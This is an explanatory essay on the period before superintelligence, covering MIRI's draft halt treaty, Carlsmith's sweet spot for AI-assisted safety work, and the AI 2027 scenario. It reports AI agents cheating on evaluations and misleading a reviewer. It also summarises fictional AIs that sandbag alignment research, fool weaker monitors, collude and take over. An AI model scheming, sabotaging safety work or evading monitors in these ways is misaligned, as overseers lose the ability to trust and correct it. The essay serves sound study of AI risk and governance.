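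The treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that allows training across many scattered sites, or that improves AI chips. Officials would interview researchers who had worked on these topics and keep track of where they were employed. This may be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total, and far fewer are essential. A small group working on a completely different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

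**Enforcement.** A member could request an inspection of a suspected site. If the executive council approved the request unanimously, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Either the US or China could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, and the other would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

Members would first impose sanctions on a country or group that seemed to be building superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The proposal cites the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb a data centre in China or the United States.

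A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and the others could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence afterwards.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign anything like this. They suggest starting gradually, with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six further papers by its governance researchers. In October 2026 MIRI also updated a memo of Chinese statements in favour of engaging on global AI governance. Those statements go back to at least 2017, but governments can make them without being ready to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres.

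### Whether a halt ends the interval

A halt would only prolong the interval. While the treaty held, it would serve the main purpose of a pivotal act, which is to stop anyone from destroying the world with AGI. But inspectors and governments would have to maintain that protection year after year, a task the 2017 plan gave to an aligned AGI.

The interval would properly end only when the coalition judged that it was safe to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open but suggest:

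- an alignment field that has been solving related problems successfully for years
- established agreement that its methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single, globally monitored project to do the building

The second condition may be impossible to meet with much confidence, since researchers could test their methods only on weaker systems. The council would also have to agree unanimously to change the treaty, so one member could keep the halt in place even after the others thought it was safe to proceed.

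Better software would meanwhile make the treaty's limits less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling threefold every year. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, but the table assumes 10²⁸ operations with 2025 methods and shows how long the treaty's limits would keep such a system out of reach at different rates of progress.

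| Computation needed falls threefold | Years until it drops below 10²⁴ (prohibited) | Years until it drops below 10²² (monitored) |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8 | 13 |
| Every three years | 25 | 38 |
| Every ten years | 84 | 126 |

At the old rate, after thirteen years anyone with 16 H100s could train the dangerous system in a week without needing permission. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider undesirable even if feasible. A halt of several decades therefore depends far more on the research ban than on the training limits.

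The ban would also have to prevent sudden discoveries. In 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. At the slowest rate in the table, one discovery of that size would use up 18 years of protection at once.

More efficient chips would also be a threat, because they make a secret data centre smaller and harder to find. The treaty would ban research on such chips but let factories keep making existing designs, though the council could cap production. A country that held a million H100s and broke the agreement could complete a training run of 10²⁸ operations in about four months. Destroying the world's chips and the factories that make them might extend that to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

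Treaties can also collapse for ordinary political reasons. The US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of unlimited duration on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the US withdrew in 2019. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. If a halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting thirty years; at 5% a year, that falls to 21%. Collapse is a state risk that the halt itself creates, but it is worth accepting if researchers use the time well to work on alignment. Uploading would be a poor use of a fragile halt, because it might yield nothing for decades. It would also probably depend on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which the draft lists among the fields that the coalition might need to restrict.

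The halt has also become harder to design since 2025. In August of that year, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so the treaty concentrates on training. Since then, AI agents in experiments by Chen and colleagues have shown research skills that could also help find better training methods. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control what people do with existing models, which the authors expect to be much harder than detecting a large training run.

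The same research skills could shorten the halt if AI systems used them to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues consider relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones are more likely to be dangerous. They expect a halt to last decades if necessary, much longer than the ten-year slowdown in the scenario *AI 2040*. Carlsmith is more hopeful that some AI systems will be capable enough to help with safety but still too weak to take over.

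## Joe Carlsmith: AI that can help with safety but cannot yet take over

Because Carlsmith hopes to get safe help from AI, he divides the interval by what AI systems can do rather than by dates. A stage could therefore last years or weeks, depending on how fast developers move through it.

### A frontier and a safety range

Carlsmith starts from a deliberately simple model that puts the power of AI systems on a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. It also has a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether that happens:

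- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It extends the safety range, for example through better control over what AI systems want or fewer opportunities for them to do harm.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in AI development would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

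Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch that reveals it, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted it.

In reality, several companies are developing advanced AI at once. A commenter on Carlsmith's next essay complained that the model blurs this, since humanity's survival depends on every developer's frontier and safety range. The commenter also asked whether "could build safely" means what a company could do if it made no mistakes or what a real company would manage. Carlsmith replied that he had named most of these complications himself and preferred a simple model. A simple model is reasonable for explaining the idea, but it is a poor guide to when the danger begins, because a careless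 company could leave its safety range while the leading company was still well inside its own.

### Two feedback loops

Developers already use AI to build better AI. As the systems improve, they can do more of the research, so the next systems improve faster. Carlsmith calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop. In the extreme case, an intelligence explosion, it could quickly push frontier capabilities beyond the safety range.

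In the AI safety feedback loop, people strengthen the security factors by using AI systems that are already safe. This lets them safely use somewhat more capable systems, which can do more of the same work. For example, AI could test alignment methods, or repair software so that a rogue system could break into fewer computers. It could also forecast risks, or help rival governments check that the other side is keeping an agreement.

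Safety work can either expand the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely as fast as the capability frontier advances, or help people hold the frontier back. But a developer that stops building more capable AI also stops getting more capable help.

The case for using AI in this way rests mainly on how much work it could do. Suppose a company's AI systems did the work of three million researchers and spent a fifth of their time on safety. In six months they would do as much safety work as 10,000 people could do in thirty years. If only capability research got this kind of help, human safety researchers would have almost no chance of keeping up unless that research halted for a long time.

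Some critics argue that the safety loop cannot start. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who say the plan has an "ordering error" because people would have to solve alignment before they could use AI labour safely and effectively. Whether they are right depends on whether AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes dangerous.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's name for the stage when AI is useful but not yet that dangerous is the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". It has two conditions:

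- The most advanced AI systems are capable enough to improve the security factors radically, if people can get them to do the work.
- Those systems have no realistic option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions that people have taken.

Better precautions can therefore widen the sweet spot without any change in the AI. AI may also become useful for some tasks sooner than for others. For example, it might be able to help governments coordinate before it could do good alignment research.

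The corresponding plan has five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it by improving the precautions.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Find ways to get the systems' full abilities applied to safety.
4. Do an enormous amount of safety work with them.
5. Hope that the situation is much better afterwards.

Suppose governments and companies would tolerate a pause of only one year. If they paused before the sweet spot, humans would have to do most of the extra research. If they paused after it, they would be working with systems that might be able to take over. Pausing during the sweet spot would give them a year of radical help from AI that cannot yet take over.

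Carlsmith does not consider this argument decisive. The total amount of restraint available may not be fixed, because an early pause could give governments practice and make a later one easier. People also have good reason to distrust a developer that rushes toward dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment.

The sweet spot is also more dangerous than any earlier stage. Its AI systems are closer to being able to take over, and the precautions may be all that prevents them from doing so. They could probably also speed up capability research dramatically if somebody used them for that. If AI made progress five times faster, a sweet spot that would have lasted two years at the old pace would last less than five months.

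Carlsmith calls the next stage the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. AI could still do safety work there, provided researchers had learnt enough about controlling its motives. The danger varies within the zone, because a takeover that needs thousands of AI systems to cooperate is less likely than one that a single system could carry out in several ways.

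There may be no sweet spot, because the abilities needed to improve safety radically might arrive at the same time as the ability to take over, or later. Developers might also pass through the sweet spot too quickly or fail to recognise it.

### Intermediate goals

Carlsmith calls the milestones on the way to a solution "waystations" and stresses that reaching one leaves open what to do next. The main waystations differ in whether they could end the interval.

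| Waystation | What it would provide | Could it lead to the end of the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Global pause | Time | Only if people used the time to solve alignment |
| Automated alignment researchers | Fast and plentiful research | Yes, if their work was sound and finished in time |
| Whole brain emulation | Fast researchers with human motives | Yes, by the same route, if the technology arrived in time |
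| Formal verification | Proofs that AI systems have certain safety properties | Yes, if the proofs covered the dangerous behaviour of superintelligence |
| Much better interpretability, meaning ways to read a model's inner workings | Evidence about what a system is trying to do | Possibly, in combination with better training methods |
| International coalition, limited bans or better forecasts | More control over the pace and direction of development | Not by themselves |

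Carlsmith is most interested in automated alignment researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sets the target as an "alignment MVP", or minimum viable product: AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and humans who could not align a superintelligence themselves might still be able to build AI researchers that could. Humans could also keep supervising those researchers, so this would not require a complete handover.

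### What automated researchers could do in 2026

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed humans on one open research problem, how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Humans might have to supervise a superintelligence in much the same way. Each method was scored by how much it recovered of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a properly taught strong model. According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days on the most promising known methods. Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days and a combined 800 hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. Both models in the test were small, with at most four billion parameters.

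In their August study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten known faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven that humans had tackled. The researchers also tried something closer to the safety loop by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated audits of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

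That comparison favors Sonnet 5, which was working directly to improve its results on the audits. The comparison with humans in the main experiment was also uneven, because each human submitted an idea they could not test and revise, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, AI already helps substantially with research that has a clear score. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human, and starting from a human's idea did not improve their results.

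### Poor research and sabotage

Most of the harder questions in alignment have no such score. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can check, from conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Conceptual research includes working out how a future system might fail and deciding whether the evidence shows that it is safe. Humans have a good record of judging experimental science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

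Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to improve ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, developers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce those results, and which ways of supervising it work best. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

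Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) how this could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They imagine each generation of AI helping to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the chance that the new system is pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is too low, developers may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. Scientists in other fields can correct bad ideas through repeated experiments, as physicists did when they abandoned the aether, but here the experiment that exposes the error could cause a catastrophe.

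Treating related papers as independent can make a risk estimate far too low, even if each individual calculation is correct. Suppose the chance that a new model is dangerous starts at 50%, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the risk falls only to about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

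Humans make this sort of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be harder to catch in AI research, for five reasons:

- Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that would not occur to a human, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the model taking it.
- Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.
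- There is far more research to check.
- Some arguments may be beyond human understanding.

They see two possible remedies, both incomplete. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't, but this is hard to confirm when nobody can judge those tasks. Developers could instead break a difficult judgement into easier ones, perhaps by having two AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and existing methods have no good way to recombine evidence when the pieces depend on one another.

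This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's order of work. He hopes to build the first automated alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, but he accepts that someone must judge whether those researchers are safe, and that this judgement is partly conceptual. Humans would have to make that judgement before they had the tools the automated researchers were supposed to provide.

Deliberate sabotage would be worse. An AI system scheming to gain power could corrupt safety research while doing honest work on capabilities, or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith has three replies. The first systems good enough to do safety research may not be schemers, since research tasks do not obviously require an AI to have long-term goals of its own. If they are schemers by default, developers may be able to detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, developers could make a schemer do research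 they can check thoroughly, while blocking its other opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until researchers could rule out scheming.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their proposals. This cheating was not sabotage in pursuit of power. But the low rate is not very reassuring, because these agents, unlike a schemer, were not trying hard to avoid detection.

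### Whether safety research can keep up

Even honest and competent AI might help capability research more than safety research. Capability researchers can often see whether a metric improved, and they can try again after a failed training run, whereas a mistaken safety assessment may not allow a second attempt. The use of AI to improve AI capabilities also has a head start. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because of AI help.

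Carlsmith replies that many of the obstacles affect both alignment and capability research. An AI that cheats on coding tests or flatters its user also causes problems for capability researchers, so companies have a strong commercial reason to solve these problems. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power, and researchers can run them much faster than experiments in biology.

These advantages may shrink. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, each method trained for about half an hour on one chip, so the agents could test hundreds of ideas. More dangerous faults may appear only after a model has been working for days, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Companies also have to choose to use their AI labour for safety, and the sweet spot is of little use if nearly all of that labour goes into building the next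 model.

### Barak's objection

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) expects no "temporal gap" between AI that can do expert research and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. His reasons are that AI's abilities are uneven, many companies are developing it at once, and industries adopt it at different speeds. He therefore rejects the idea that an expert AI scientist will solve alignment before anyone deploys powerful AI widely. By the time a superhuman safety researcher existed, AI would already be doing many jobs in which it could cause enormous harm.

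Barak also thinks safety needs many layers of defence, which take time to install, rather than one brilliant discovery. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data is authentic, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak would devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety at all times, rather than plan to use AI for safety first and for everything else later.

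The events of 2026 support Barak's view on deployment. Claude Opus 4.8, which did most of the research for Chen and colleagues, was released as a product while alignment was still unsolved, rather than kept for internal research.

But Carlsmith's sweet spot does not require a gap of that kind. It ends when AI systems gain a realistic option of taking over, and millions of people could be using them before then. He also wants as much AI safety work as possible at every stage, which fits well with a constant share of computing power. Wide deployment makes the sweet spot harder to preserve, though, because systems that run important infrastructure have more ways to do harm. And if abilities arrive unevenly, companies and governments may never agree that they have reached the point where they should stop.

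### Restraint as a series of decisions

Carlsmith published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. He worked at Anthropic by then but was writing for himself. He now prefers a system of repeated red and green lights to a single long stay in the sweet spot. Under this system, developers must show at each new level of capability that the next step is safe enough. He calls the first task "building the brakes", by which he means giving governments and companies the ability to stop if the evidence warrants it.

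Carlsmith thinks cooperation may be easier than people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. Suppose instead that the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence alone, 60% if a rival builds it first and 10% if both go slowly. You would want to rush if the rival was rushing, but if the rival was holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, which is probably not worth the advantage gained. Both sides can settle on caution if each expects it of the other. Carlsmith acknowledges that this fails if one government does not believe in the danger.

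He thinks an agreement centred on AI chips could hold for at least a few years but doubts it could last decades. One reason, as with MIRI's draft treaty, is that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability. At the rate he cites, a halving about every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but AI researchers could speed it up.

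Green lights are also difficult because a country might have to show that its next model is safe by revealing its most valuable technical secrets to inspectors, who could pass them to a rival. One country could avoid this by imposing the rules on everyone else, but that would concentrate power dangerously. Carlsmith regards such concentration as one of the main ways restraint could do more harm than good.

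He also disagrees with demands for proof or near-universal agreement before development resumes. He would wait only while each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the state risk it adds, which he puts at about 0.1%. He expects the first few years of delay to pass this test easily but is much less certain about decades. This is a lower standard than the one Scher and colleagues suggest for ending their halt, and it would let the interval end while some risk of misalignment remains.

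Carlsmith sees automated alignment research as the main purpose of those few years. The agreement would therefore have to let researchers keep using capable AI systems and large amounts of computing power, both of which a cheating country could use to automate capability research instead.

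## AI 2027: an interval that closes within months

In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described how transformative AI might arrive in a world much like today's, with little preparation. In his story, early systems visibly misbehave. Some invent data to make a new algorithm look better than the old one, and others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. Companies penalise whatever they catch, which trains away the misbehaviour people can see and leaves the rest. AIs given more freedom then seem to do better work without causing problems, so companies check them less. A reader objected that developers could build in hard limits, for instance by keeping the program that makes a plan separate from the one that carries it out. Karnofsky replied that such precautions are slow and complicated, and that the temptation to skip them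 would grow as AI became more capable.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates and numbers to a similar story. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the first AI that can replace human programmers.

### Why 2027

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026, in which he predicted training runs costing $100 million and controls on AI chip exports. OpenAI hired him a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. After publicly breaking with the company in 2024, he founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

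AI 2027 has five authors. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 role-playing exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they reached was a disaster. They also wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, which they found harder.

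The title "AI 2027" refers to the year that Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors thought most likely. In April 2025 their median dates for a "superhuman coder", the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to exist, ranged from 2028 to 2030. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The medians were later than 2027 because AI could arrive long after that year but not long before it. The authors added a note about this to their website in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

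In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task in about a year. AI 2027 also describes a pace five times faster or slower as plausible, so this could take anywhere from under three months to five years.

### From coding agents to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. In 2025 the public starts using AI agents as personal assistants, though they are clumsy, and coding agents start to change programmers' jobs. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can help with AI research, because a company that automates its research can progress faster than its competitors.

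AI 2027 measures this help with a multiplier. At 1.5×, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its normal speed. A multiplier of 10× therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

| System | Date | Research speed-up | What OpenBrain knows about its alignment | The truth in the story |
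|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5×, later 2× | It flatters researchers and lies in a few staged tests | Unclear whether its honesty is deep or shallow |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3× | It might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped; nobody knows whether it would want to | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4×, then 10× by June | It lies less as training goes on, or lies better | Misaligned, but not plotting |
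| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50× | There are signs of sabotage, none of them conclusive | Scheming against the company |

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, and Chinese spies steal it in February. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find two breakthroughs. One is a training loop in which a model works on a problem at length, a new model learns to reach the same answer quickly, and the process repeats. The other lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. A fragment of text carries about 17 bits of information, and the lists can carry more than a thousand times as much, but people can't read them.

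The result is Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments need chips and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

The company's alignment plan resembles Leike's. OpenBrain will align Agent-3 with existing methods, check that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to align its successor. The first step partly succeeds, because Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which is often what is good. The check is inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour is equally consistent with real alignment, alignment that would vanish in new circumstances, and patient deception. OpenBrain still goes on to use Agent-3 to align its successor.

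Agent-3 probably falls within Carlsmith's sweet spot. That stage lasts six months, and OpenBrain spends most of it on building something more capable.

Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but except in a few subjects where answers could be checked, the graders couldn't tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to advance AI research and sees everything else as a nuisance. It deliberately underperforms on the few lines of alignment research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

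### How the speed-up uses up the time

Suppose a safety team needs three months to investigate a suspicious result while other research continues. At 1.5×, the company makes four and a half months' worth of ordinary progress on algorithms in that time. At 10× it makes two and a half years' worth, and at 50× more than twelve years' worth, so the model the team studied is long obsolete by the time the team reports.

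The work also speeds up until humans need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 help supervise. Later, OpenBrain has Agent-3 supervise Agent-4, which is smarter than Agent-3 and able to look good to it.

The same AI labour could in principle speed up alignment research just as much, as Carlsmith hopes. In *AI 2027* that hope fails because Agent-3 can't judge alignment work any better than its makers could, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, and because Agent-4 deliberately does some of that work badly.

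### The vote

In September, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been spending effort on sabotage. Detectors for thoughts about deception and takeover keep going off, but they are known for false alarms. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and return to Agent-3, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

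Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press in October. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the scenario splits at the committee's vote.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. By November, Agent-4 has built Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain monitors Agent-5 with older models, which can't understand it, and with Agent-4, which is colluding with it.

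Agent-5 gains power without a coup by giving officials excellent advice, trading favours and keeping alarming evidence from the committee. China, frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. The American and Chinese AIs later merge their aims in a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, leaving the AIs in sole control.

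In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that links Agent-4's copies, so they have to write to one another in English. Several dozen outside researchers join the project, question isolated copies about their past work and catch them in contradictory lies. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has largely learnt how to read the inner workings of AI models and has hidden this. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

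The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English. It is still misaligned, but researchers can read its plans and see exactly how its goals differ from the intended ones. It speeds up research 20×, compared with 70× for Agent-4. With its help, researchers find a better training method and by January 2028 have an aligned system, Safer-2. Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4, whose work humans can no longer follow.

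Power passes to the Oversight Committee, which by then has ten to twenty members, including the President and the heads of the main AI companies. The government has pushed OpenBrain's rivals to sell it most of their chips, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent's superintelligence is misaligned and secretly betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. A world government under American control follows. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee hands its power to Congress or keeps it permanently.

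The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. It works because researchers solve alignment within three months of the vote, which the authors call optimistic. They did not recommend either course. In July 2026 they proposed a verified slowdown that might last a decade (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### What makes the interval so short

Automated research shortens the interval most directly. AI 2027 estimates the time between two milestones by starting with how long humans alone would take and then adjusting for help from AI. If a step would take humans ten years of research on algorithms, a constant 50× speed-up would cut it to about ten weeks. A 5× speed-up would cut it to two years, which is long enough for a serious safety programme or a treaty negotiation. The length of the interval therefore depends heavily on the multiplier at the top of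 the range, and nobody has observed a speed-up close to that size.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from using the available time. Only company leaders, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI testers have an agreement to examine new models, but OpenBrain applies it only to public releases. Voters and Congress first hear of Agent-4 through the leak, two months before superintelligence arrives.

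OpenBrain's lead over China is only two months, which becomes an argument for carrying on. DeepCent was about six months behind in 2026 and catches up partly by stealing Agent-2. Better security in early 2027 might have made the committee's choice much easier, although OpenBrain's leaders could also have used a longer lead to go faster.

Finally, the scenario requires misalignment that training hides. If Agent-4 were openly disobedient, OpenBrain would fix it or stop using it. AI 2027 acknowledges that its story would be much more hopeful if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in readable English. The Claude Mythos 5 break-in suggests that readable reasoning may help less than AI 2027 expected, because the model's written reasoning misled its monitor. The slowdown ending depends on people being able to trust such reasoning.

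### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* supports its dates with a computer model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025).

The model uses METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. It starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

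4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

The doublings take no more than 45 months in total, however many there are, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon within that time from any starting point. When someone ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the forecast still peaked in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The required time horizon also makes surprisingly little difference. One forecaster required a horizon of one and a half months of human work and another required ten years, about eighty times as much. On the accelerating curve, reaching the first takes about 29 months and reaching the second about 37. With a constant doubling time, they would take about 45 and 73 months. These figures leave out the speedup from AI research assistance, which the model adds afterwards.

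titotal found other faults:

- The model's formula for AI assistance implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters put the gain at 3–30%.
- The write-up of the preferred method described a curve through scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.
- A graph that the team circulated as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.
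- METR had only eleven data points, and titotal could draw six curves that arguably fit them. Depending on the curve and the finishing line, superhuman coders arrived within a year, in ten years or never.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He admitted that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended the use of judgement, arguing that many important factors have no data and that a model that left them out would be worse. He said that even without built-in acceleration, the rest of the model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. His revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030.

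In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That is a fair point about forecasting in general, but it does not justify a curve that gives nearly the same date whether the starting time horizon is nanoseconds or minutes. The model's dates mostly express its authors' judgement, which may still be good, as Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests.

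The critique by titotal also covers only the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive, not the separate forecast of how quickly superintelligence would follow. The nine-month estimate for that second step therefore needs its own evidence.

### The record so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, August 2026) are both self-assessments. The table combines their findings.

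| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Agents in 2025 that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice | Broadly right, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable |
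| A leading company 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | A lead of 0–2 months |
| Coding automation in early 2026 | Right |
| China about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly right; one index gave four months, which may be too low |
| China merges its AI projects and puts the state behind them in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| A leading company secure against major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Probably not |

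In February the authors estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. They were grading their own forecast, and averaging revenue, computing power and test scores into one speed involves many choices. The individual results are more informative, and they show that the forecast was somewhat early but mostly right about the direction.

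The speed-up of AI research is harder to score. The authors gave themselves a lower grade partly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. A METR trial published after the scenario found that experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI tools. One author, commenting for the AI Futures Project (2026), thought the grade was arguably too harsh because AI assistance improved a good deal during the year.

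In the scenario, AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.9 at the end of 2026. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, probably mostly because of AI. The two figures measure different things, since METR's covers growth in a model's abilities from all causes, but METR's estimate still makes the scenario's central mechanism look more plausible than it did in 2025.

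The missed prediction about China matters more than an ordinary miss because competition with a state-backed Chinese project persuades half the committee to continue. Competition between American companies may create the same pressure. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) replaces the single leader with three companies only a month apart. However, the US government could slow all three at once without a treaty, while it would need one to slow DeepCent.

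The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts during 2025 and shortened them again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At three quarters of the scenario's pace, going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take a year instead of nine months.

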